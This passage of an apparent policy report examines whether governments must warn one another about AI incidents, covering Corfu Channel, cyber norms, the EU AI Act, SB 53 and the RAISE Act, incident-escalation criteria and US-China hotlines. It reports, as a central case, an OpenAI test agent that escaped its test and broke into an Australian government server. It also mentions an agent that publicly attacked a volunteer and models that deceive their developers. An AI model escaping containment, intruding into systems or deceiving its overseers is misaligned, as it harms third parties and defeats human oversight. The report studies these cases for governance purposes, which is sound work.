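The duty in *Corfu Channel* has no such physical limit, so it could cover acts committed through a computer, but it depends on what the state knows. International law does not attribute a private company's conduct to a government merely because the company is based in that country, and presumably the same is true of the company's knowledge. OpenAI knew from mid-August that one of its models had entered an Australian server, but the United States did not know unless OpenAI told US officials.

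The judges inferred from Albania's close watch on the channel that it knew about the mines. It would be hard to infer the same kind of knowledge about the United States, whose officials do not routinely watch OpenAI's training runs. Australia could argue that by late July the whole world knew that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked another organisation, and that a careful government would then have asked the company who else they had attacked. OpenAI looked into that question itself and had an answer in about three weeks.

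This argument relies less on *Corfu Channel* than on due diligence, which in the 2025 climate opinion includes a duty to seek knowledge of environmental risks. Applying that duty to software would be new, though fairly natural.

There is also some doubt about what danger remained to be warned of. The agent had left the portal in June, leaving behind knowledge of a hole in the server that anyone else could have found and used until Australian staff closed it in September. A warning in mid-August would have let them close it about a month sooner. Like the minefield, the hole was a danger to whoever came next, but it was in Australia's own system, whereas the mines were in the waters of the state that had to give the warning.

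### Voluntary norms for cyberspace

Governments have tried to adapt the *Corfu Channel* rule to computers. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts, which included American, Chinese and Russian members, agreed on eleven norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. One norm is that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information and communications technology.

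The norms are voluntary, and this one may not cover a company's accident. An internationally wrongful act is a breach of international law by a state, and such an accident is not obviously one, even if a government would have broken the law by doing the same thing on purpose.

A successor group said in 2021 that in such cases the affected state should notify the state from which the activity comes, rather than the other way around. The notified state should then acknowledge the message and help to investigate. This suits ordinary hacking, because the victim usually notices first, but it would not have helped Australia, which had noticed nothing. Another of the 2015 norms, that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, comes closer to what OpenAI eventually did, but it sets no deadline and does not require anyone to notify a foreign government.

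Governments also disagree about whether a binding duty of due diligence exists in cyberspace alongside the norms. The Netherlands and Japan have said it does. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule. An affected state that relied on due diligence after an AI incident would have to establish that the duty exists before arguing that it was breached.

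### Treaties and the duty to regulate

Some scholars think states already have a wider obligation. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law requires governments to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. They conclude that because experts cannot rule out extinction from AI, governments must act before anyone can say how likely it is.

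The first step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the legal scope of the precautionary principle is still debated, and the United States has long resisted treating it as a binding rule. States also owe human-rights duties mainly to people under their own jurisdiction, so someone in Sydney would have trouble invoking the United States' duty to protect life.

Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would establish only a duty to regulate. A government could license every large training run and inspect every laboratory without telling other governments anything. A duty to warn would need a further premise, perhaps that no state can reduce a shared threat to life while withholding evidence of it from the others. That extension seems reasonable for an extinction risk, but it would not cover a breach of a statistics portal.

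In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Article 25 requires parties to exchange, "as appropriate", relevant and useful information about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article mentions risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector, so it could cover an incident like OpenAI's.

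Article 25 is a weak duty to warn. It sets no deadline and names no office to receive messages, and the words "as appropriate" let each government decide when to share. Parties need not apply the convention to national security activities. The convention also largely excludes research on systems not yet available to outside users, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, but signing alone does not bind it to the terms.

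### What developers must report at home

National and regional laws are more exact. They put the duty on companies and give them deadlines in days or hours.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two reporting rules. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. It will have little effect until the main high-risk rules apply, and the EU has postponed those to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. It requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 specifies the deadline in days.

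California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). China's nearest equivalent is a set of measures on cybersecurity incidents that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued in 2025. The measures cover AI services that operate on networks in China, though they are not specific to AI.

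| Rule | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | In force | Must a foreign government be told? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authority of the member state where the incident happened, which informs the European Commission | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 | No duty towards states outside the EU |
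| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | The same kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 | No duty towards states outside the EU |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident": chiefly death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | January 2026 | No |
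| New York, RAISE Act | "Critical safety incident", defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | No |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Incidents above set levels of damage | 1 to 4 hours for most operators, depending on their type | Cyberspace authorities, sector regulators or police | November 2025 | No |

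Most of the deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of the incident or decides that it qualifies, so they are less strict than they look. OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach until August, so a 72-hour rule would have removed most of the last four weeks of delay but none of the first eight.

SB 53 was in force throughout the Medicare episode and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, but the company probably had nothing to report. Nobody died or was injured, and the law treats harm as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A model can also trigger a report by deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agent got round Australia's controls, but there is no public sign that it deceived OpenAI. If the breach had qualified, the 15-day reporting deadline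 would have passed around 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

The European code, which OpenAI has signed, fits more closely because it mentions cybersecurity breaches and allows only five days to report them. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and this model was not meant for release, so OpenAI could argue that the rule did not apply. If it did apply, OpenAI would have reported to Brussels, where nobody had a duty to tell Canberra.

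Australia had no reporting rule for such cases, and the companies decided whether to disclose them, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against unauthorised intrusion into computers. Prosecution might make developers more careful in their tests, but it could also make them slower to disclose a breach that the victim has not noticed, unless the law also requires them to report it.

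### From the company's report to a foreign government

For a nuclear accident, written rules cover every step of the reporting chain, from the plant's operator to the affected states. Suppose an American developer discovers that its AI agent has damaged a system in Australia. If the harm is grave enough, California's SB 53 requires the developer to tell a state emergency office. That office may pass the report to the federal government, but the law does not require it to. No general rule appears to oblige the US government to tell the Australian government.

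European law comes a little closer to a duty to warn. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where this is necessary and a confidentiality arrangement is in place. Without this provision, an official could say that a company's trade secrets prevented any disclosure. Officials can still decide not to share the information.

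A domestic incident report can affect a government's duties to other states, because it gives the government the knowledge that *Corfu Channel* requires for a duty to warn. International law treats regional authorities as organs of the state, so the United States might be held to know what was reported to California's emergency office, even if nobody in Washington had read the report. No court has applied this reasoning to AI. If one did, every domestic reporting law would bring the government that passed it closer to a duty to warn other states. A government that preferred not to know could avoid this by requiring no reports, and only the vaguer standard of due diligence would then constrain it.

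Australia is working on a more direct route. On 10 November, Albanese said the government had accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, including mandatory reporting by AI companies of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The review's text says only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a reporting requirement.

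Such a law would require the foreign developer to report directly to the affected state, even if the state of origin knew nothing or did not want to help. It would work best for a country like Australia, where OpenAI has customers and wants more. A small state where the company does no business could do little to enforce a similar law. The law would also depend on someone reading the report promptly, and at Services Australia a message went unread for almost 36 hours.

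## Which AI incidents should trigger a warning to other governments

A government may learn that an AI system under its jurisdiction broke into a foreign server, or that someone stole a model from one of its companies. Whether it must tell other governments depends on the trigger, the condition that requires notification. Warnings will come late if the trigger requires proof of serious harm, but if it covers every malfunction, officials abroad will get so many warnings that they stop reading them.

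A looser trigger misses fewer important incidents but produces more false warnings. Suppose developers notice 1,000 odd events in a year, ten of which matter to another country. A loose trigger that catches nine of the ten but also fires on 5% of the rest produces about 59 warnings, 50 of them false. A strict trigger that fires on only 0.5% of the rest produces about five false warnings, but it might catch only six of the ten. The better choice depends on how much harm a false warning does and how much a missed one does, and there are no good estimates of either for AI.

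Researchers generally favour AI incident reporting, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that their proposals differ in design and sometimes conflict. Drafters can choose from three basic models.

- **A general standard** describes the kind of event that matters and leaves the state of origin to judge whether one has happened. The Early Notification Convention works this way. A standard can cover events that its drafters never imagined, but a reluctant government can decide that its own accident falls short.
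- **A list** names events that a state must always report. It leaves less to argue about, but it misses whatever the drafters left out.
- **A decision tree** takes officials through fixed questions, and the answers determine whether they must notify. It copes with new events better than a list does, and other governments can challenge a particular answer.

### The health rules: a list and four questions

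The International Health Regulations (2005) require 196 states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a co-ordinated response. Officials decide whether an event qualifies using the list and short decision tree in Annex 2.

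The annex first lists four diseases for which a state must report every case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). According to the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, this is because even one case is unusual or unexpected and may seriously affect public health.

Other events of potential international concern, including those with an unknown cause, go through four questions, as WHO's *Reporting events* sets out:

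1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. Suppose a hospital admits a dozen people with severe pneumonia and the laboratory cannot find the cause. The illness is serious and the cluster is unexpected, so the government must notify WHO without waiting for the cause to be identified.

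The two-out-of-four rule avoids a weakness of the nuclear convention, which lets a government avoid notifying by denying any one part of the test. Under Annex 2, a government that disputes how serious an outbreak is must still notify if the outbreak is unusual and likely to spread. But each government answers the questions about its own outbreak, and may not do so honestly.

The 24-hour limit also allows more time than it seems to, because it runs from the state's assessment of the event, and Article 6, as reproduced by the Council of the EU, sets no limit on how long that assessment may take. WHO expects it to take no more than 48 hours. Several governments, including India, New Zealand, Russia and the United States, proposed adding a 48-hour limit to the article, according to a compilation of amendments by WHO (2023). Even for a listed disease, the UK government's *International Health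 Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* counts the 24 hours from confirmation of the case, though officials may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO sooner.

### Eight criteria for AI incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a much longer decision tree for AI in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, written for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. They drew 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields such as health and finance, and kept eight. The tree sorts incidents into three outcomes. "Escalate" calls for an international response, "alert" means sending information or offering support, and "discard" means no international action.

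The assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. **Was AI a causal factor?** The assessor also records a level of confidence. If AI's role is unclear, the case stays open while someone investigates.
2. **Is the system in scope?** Some laws exclude military or national security uses. The authors propose no exclusions.
3. **Has an immediate trigger occurred?** There are three: an AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a model that would add significantly to the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system. Any of these means escalation. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it without the developer's safeguards.)
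4. **Is the incident part of a pattern?** The assessor looks for related incidents with the same root cause. The time window is about 30 days for a technical cause such as a shared model or dataset, 60 days for similar uses or users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in unrelated models. If there is a match, the assessor adds up the harm.
5. **Is the harm severe?** The assessor first checks whether the harm fits one of ten categories, which range from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and then rates it on a five-level scale. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) means escalation.
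6. **Does containing the spread need international co-ordination?** Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if stopping it requires action abroad. Other harm spreading across borders leads to an alert.
7. **Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad?** This covers an incident that has stopped spreading but has done permanent damage that other countries will feel. It means escalation.
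8. **Was there a near miss?** An alert follows if the event would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers' systems or other countries. Otherwise the assessor discards the case.

One answer can be enough to escalate an incident, unlike under Annex 2. An incident can escalate at criterion 3 with no confirmed victim, or at criterion 6 with modest harm.

### How the criteria performed

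Gomez and colleagues walked ten real incidents through the tree, then changed details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change. Five incidents escalated:

- State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries.
- xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak.
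- Chatbot users in several countries suffered psychological harm.
- Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news.
- A linked network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda for AI models to absorb in training.

Two of the five incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. The assessors discarded the remaining three: an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because AI's role was unconfirmed; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets; and a school shooting in Canada, where AI had not caused the harm.

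The tree worked best on discrete, severe events with a clear AI role and handled psychological harm badly. Neither the Grok images nor the chatbot cases reached level 4 in any single category, because the scale measures things like casualties and financial loss. The paper calls the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for psychological harm. Both cases escalated only because the harm crossed borders. Elsewhere, though, the paper says the severity criterion caught the Grok images once the assessors had added up the harm. The paper is also inconsistent about military systems, since it excludes none at criterion 2 but discards the targeting case under a military exclusion.

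These inconsistencies matter because a decision tree is supposed to lead officials with the same facts to the same answer. If its designers give conflicting accounts of their own test, officials in rival governments will probably disagree more. The paper acknowledges that other assessors might judge the incidents differently and recommends trying the criteria in exercises with several organisations. The test is still useful for finding gaps, such as the missing scale for psychological harm.

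### Acting before anyone confirms harm

The paper's most important finding is that existing laws often apply only after harm is confirmed. California's SB 53, for example, covers the theft of model weights only if it kills or injures someone. A developer can detect the theft but is unlikely to see what the thief does with the weights. By the time anyone traces a death to the theft, it may be too late to contain the model.

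SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers is one exception. The European code of practice is another, because it treats the theft of model weights as a reportable cybersecurity breach. The finding therefore applies better to the statutes than to the code.

Gomez and colleagues argue that three conditions together justify escalation before confirmed harm:

- There is little time to intervene.
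- Severe, irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
- No single actor can see both how the risk is developing and the harm it causes.

The third condition is the best argument for a duty to warn. If the developer sees the theft and a foreign hospital sees the victims, neither can connect the two unless someone passes the information on. The second condition is much harder to apply, because nobody knows how often stolen weights would lead to a disaster. Choosing the three immediate triggers in advance is a sensible way to avoid estimating a probability during an incident, but the choice rests on judgement rather than a record of past thefts.

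They illustrate the finding with the Canadian shooting. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account for violent activity but did not tell the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold of a credible and imminent risk. The case shows how a high threshold can prevent a warning, but it is an awkward example for this decision tree because criterion 1 excludes it.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend working out who can observe each stage of an incident before setting a trigger. A government could then make notification depend on something its developers will see.

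### The OECD's common form

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. It also defines serious incidents, serious hazards and disasters, but leaves each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

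*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turned these definitions into a reporting form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal collected 88 possible items from four existing systems and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The form is non-binding, according to the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*.

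The OECD form does not specify which incidents require a warning to another government. It standardises the contents of a report but does not set out who must send one, when, or to whom. It would also need changes before governments could use it for warnings. The country where the incident occurred, the date and the developer's name are all optional, so a report could be complete under OECD rules without identifying the affected state. A shared form would still help with criterion 4, because officials cannot spot a pattern across companies that describe their incidents in incompatible ways.

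### Three incidents, scored under each model

The Medicare intrusion and two hypothetical cases show where the models differ. In the first hypothetical case, an unknown intruder copies the weights of a highly capable, unreleased AI model from an American company, and nobody knows where the copy went or whether anyone has used it. In the second, a user abroad repeatedly asks a public AI model for help making a nerve agent. The AI model refuses every time, and the developer closes the account.

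The scoring below is illustrative. It assumes that the government of the state of origin knows what the developer knows, which was not true in August 2026. An event meets the general standard, which is adapted from the nuclear one, if it could be significant for another state's safety. The list consists of the three immediate triggers in criterion 3. For the health questions, "spread" means harm reaching more countries, and the fourth question becomes whether other countries might restrict the AI service.

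| Model | Medicare intrusion | Stolen weights | Failed misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General standard | Arguable | Probably warn | No warning |
| List | No warning | Warn immediately | No warning |
| Health questions | Warn | Warn | No warning |
| Eight criteria | Discard, alert or escalate | Escalate | Discard |
| OECD severity label (no duty to warn) | Incident or hazard | Serious hazard | Hazard |

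The models differ most on the Medicare case. Under the general standard, the United States could argue that some unpublished statistics had no bearing on Australia's safety, and Australia could reply that the stolen credentials might have led to something worse. The list does not cover the case, because the agent gave no help with weapons, nobody took OpenAI's weights, and the test run was over when the company found the breach. Under the health questions, the impact is not serious, but two answers are yes, because the event was unusual and an agent that had entered one foreign site could have entered others.

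The eight criteria do not settle whether the intrusion warrants a warning. Taken alone, it did limited harm in one country, so it fails the first test in criterion 6, which requires harm in at least two. This is a strange result for an international framework, since a warning ordinarily involves one state of origin and one affected state. The assessor might then discard the case, or send an alert if a similar intrusion elsewhere could have been severe.

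An assessor might escalate the incident for either of two other reasons. The assessor might treat the exposed credentials as continuing harm that only Australia could stop. Or, if the intrusion shared a technical cause with the attack on Hugging Face, the assessor might group the two, because the attack began 23 days later, within the 30-day window, and together they did harm in two countries.

The stolen weights are a much easier case. The list and the eight criteria both call for an immediate warning if the model is dangerous enough. A government applying the general standard should probably warn as well, but it could wait on the grounds that there is no known victim. The health questions also lead to a warning, because the theft is unusual and the copy could be used anywhere.

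None of the models requires a warning about the nerve agent requests, although the OECD label of "hazard" might still put the event on record. But criterion 8 would support an alert if the user had found a way around the safeguards that also worked on other companies' AI models. Gomez and colleagues have not settled how to treat harm prevented by a working safeguard, as opposed to harm prevented by luck. A clear rule would help, since developers block many such requests and few need to be reported to a foreign government.

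A deadline could also have brought the warning forward. OpenAI identified the Medicare breach by 12 August. If it had told the US government that day, and the health time limits had applied, a warning would have been due by about 15 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

### False alarms

The ten test incidents were chosen to cover different kinds of serious risk, and half of them escalated, so they provide little evidence about how often the tree would raise false alarms. Estimating that would require running it on hundreds of ordinary reports.

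Having an alert as well as an escalation should make mistakes less disruptive. An official in Canberra can read an alert about a flaw in another country's software and do nothing, whereas people are expected to leave other work to deal with an escalation. But governments would have to distinguish between the two in practice, and a nervous official may escalate everything to avoid blame.

Some harms are so constant that they would trigger warnings all the time. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because people use ChatGPT all over the world, criterion 6 would call for escalation every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the approach that financial firms and regulators take to fraud, which is to expect a certain level of losses and act when losses rise abnormally. That would work for AI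 only if companies measured the same thing in the same way, which they do not yet do.

### Harm that no developer can see

Triggers based on what a developer can observe would catch stolen weights but miss other threats. The Russian propaganda network produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence services, journalists and outside auditors uncovered it, and one audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time. A duty to notify therefore has to cover everything the government knows, including what it learns from its intelligence agencies, and not only what companies report. Governments will be reluctant to share intelligence, but a warning can describe a threat without revealing how they found it.

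### Definitions that age

A dangerous AI model may seem ordinary a year after its release, whereas smallpox stays the same disease. The trigger for stolen weights depends on whether the model adds "significantly" to the risk of misuse, and a model adds less once anyone can download an equally capable one. A fixed threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, would be easier to apply, but it would soon cover models that no longer add much risk and might miss smaller, more dangerous ones.

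The health question about unusual events has the opposite problem. An AI agent breaking into a government website was unusual in June 2026. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unintended actions by its agents, and an official could reasonably call another break-in normal. The same intrusion might then get only one yes answer and trigger no warning, although it would harm the victim just as much. The drafters of an AI list could describe categories, as Annex 2 does with "a new subtype" of influenza, and review them every year. Gomez and colleagues cite the annual review of banned practices under the EU's AI Act as a precedent.

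### Finding the affected state

Australia was easy to identify as the affected state because the agent had entered an Australian server. If model weights are stolen, the affected state could be any country where the thief or a buyer uses the copy. A duty to notify only the states "likely" to suffer harm would therefore give the state of origin an excuse to notify none.

The health rules avoid this difficulty by having governments notify WHO, so the reporting government does not have to work out who is at risk. For AI, a reasonable rule would require direct notice to any state whose systems or people an incident has already harmed, and general notice to all participating states when it is unclear where the danger will spread. General notice is less useful to a country that cannot act on it. States report to WHO every year on 15 capacities for dealing with health emergencies, but AI has no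 equivalent, so the sender would not know which recipients needed help.

Affected states are even harder to identify when a public model causes widespread harm. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations into the Grok images, which gave a clear list of affected states. But for psychological harm, OpenAI published only a worldwide figure, and most of the confirmed cases came from reporting in the United States, so other governments could not tell how many of their own people were at risk. To fix this, developers would have to break such figures down by country, and the OECD would have to make the country field on its form mandatory.

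## Channels between governments for AI incident warnings

A government that decides to warn another still has to reach someone who will read the message, believe it and act on it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, and a message between governments can go unread in the same way. To prevent this, governments can set up an incident channel, a standing line between named officials on each side.

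### More than a telephone line

In a hypothetical case, a US developer discovers at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, which is Sunday afternoon in Beijing, that an agent it was testing has entered the control network of a Chinese electricity company. The developer immediately tells the US government, and officials want to warn China.

The Americans need the name of an office in Beijing, and somebody there has to be on duty. That person must understand what an AI agent can do and be able to call the electricity company without waiting for a minister's permission. A fixed message format would save time on both sides. It would leave less to translate and include fields for the facts that Chinese engineers need from the Americans, such as when the agent got in, which accounts it used and whether the developer has stopped it.

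The Chinese office then has to authenticate the message, because a criminal who could forge a warning might scare the company into shutting down a power station. American officials also need a reply. Without one, they cannot tell whether China is investigating the intrusion or preparing to retaliate for it. A duty to answer could require China only to acknowledge receipt within an hour.

A warning channel between governments works only if people use it regularly. Officials change jobs, phone numbers go out of date, and a duty officer who has never seen a message may not know how to handle one. When the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline between their leaders in 1963, the operators sent each other test messages every hour. The hotline carried text instead of speech because written messages are harder to misunderstand.

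### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Arms control offers a working model. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, and both opened in 1988. The American centre is in the State Department, and the other is in the Russian defence ministry. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes them as a secure, round-the-clock link for notices and other messages under arms control agreements.

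Under a 1988 agreement, a government that plans to launch a long-range ballistic missile uses the link to notify the other government at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will land. One government's centre sends the notice to the other's as a short formatted message, and staff there pass it to the officers who watch for attacks. When those officers detect the launch, they already have an innocent explanation and can check it against the missile's path.

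Both countries test missiles regularly, so the centres are in use even when there is no crisis. They handled far more messages under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, with over 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023. Russia suspended that treaty in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, and stopped sending the notices the treaty required. But Russia said it would keep announcing launches under the 1988 agreement. The launch notices seem to have survived because they were useful to both militaries.

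In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres for messages about cybersecurity incidents as well. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the US presidential election. Russia received the warning but continued to deny interfering, and the channel could not settle whether the accusation was true.

AI fits this model less well than missiles do. Al-Sayed points out that a government announcing a launch owns the missile and knows when it will fly. Companies carry out frontier AI research, and some of the recent intrusions came to light only because a company reported itself. A working line would still help a government that heard of an incident through a voluntary report, so Al-Sayed goes too far in concluding that an AI version of the centres would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies.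 But governments could not use the line to warn each other about incidents that developers kept to themselves.

A missile launch notice announces a planned event that the other side's satellites can confirm. An AI warning would usually describe an accident that has already happened, and the recipient might have no independent way to check it. In this respect AI warnings would be more like the cybersecurity messages than the missile notices, and much less is on record about the cybersecurity messages.

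### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries since 2008. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, list the occasions when these lines failed. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island in 2001. China left the defence link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

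The defence link also requires 48 hours' notice for a call. In the case of the electricity company, the two militaries could have spoken on Tuesday.

China never formally suspended the defence link. According to Elmgren and Koh, it made the link unusable by cancelling several related military talks as part of a broader retaliation for Pelosi's visit. Answering a call between leaders or generals is itself a political act, and Chinese officials may have wanted to agree on a position before picking up. An AI accident that damaged something in China could produce the same reaction when American officials most needed to explain themselves.

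There is some reason to expect a technical channel to do better. In all four cases, both governments already knew something serious had happened, and the caller mainly wanted to calm the other side down. A message about an agent in a power company's network would instead give China information it could use to protect itself. Nobody has tried this, so it is unknown whether that would be enough to get an answer during a crisis.

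The maritime talks have a better record, though politics has disrupted them too. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, officers from the United States and China meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. China cancelled these meetings after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in 2024. The latest took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Officers reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on an agenda for 2027. The talks went ahead even though the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips two days before they opened.

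The talks continued through a dispute over chips but stopped over one about Taiwan. They can help officers learn from past incidents, but they cannot replace a hotline that someone answers during an incident.

### The US–China AI channel

China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI after President Donald Trump visited Beijing earlier in 2026. At the time, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists.

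During trade talks in the United States on 20 September, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Both governments then referred to the "next" exchange because China's commerce ministry counts these talks as the first AI dialogue (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

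The White House announced an agreement five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The Chinese State Council published its version on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
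| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text did not include this. The difference is probably harmless, although an official reading the term literally could argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not a "super intelligence" incident.

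The White House said that the two countries had "established" the dialogue but had only "agreed to establish" the channel. The November date applied to the dialogue. Neither government promised to warn the other about anything in particular. The agreement is a political commitment to build the channel and creates no legal duty to use it.

The US and Chinese governments set different limits on their dialogue on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

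Bessent returned to the subject in New York on 10 November, saying that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between their systems, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods of testing models before release. He said either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This last statement is the clearest public sign that the channel would carry warnings from the state of origin, as well as questions and complaints from the affected state.

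Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account reported by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control. Neither that account nor Bessent's remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentioned the incident channel. Bessent described an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the meeting included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Officials may still have been working on the channel, but neither leader announced any progress on it at the summit.

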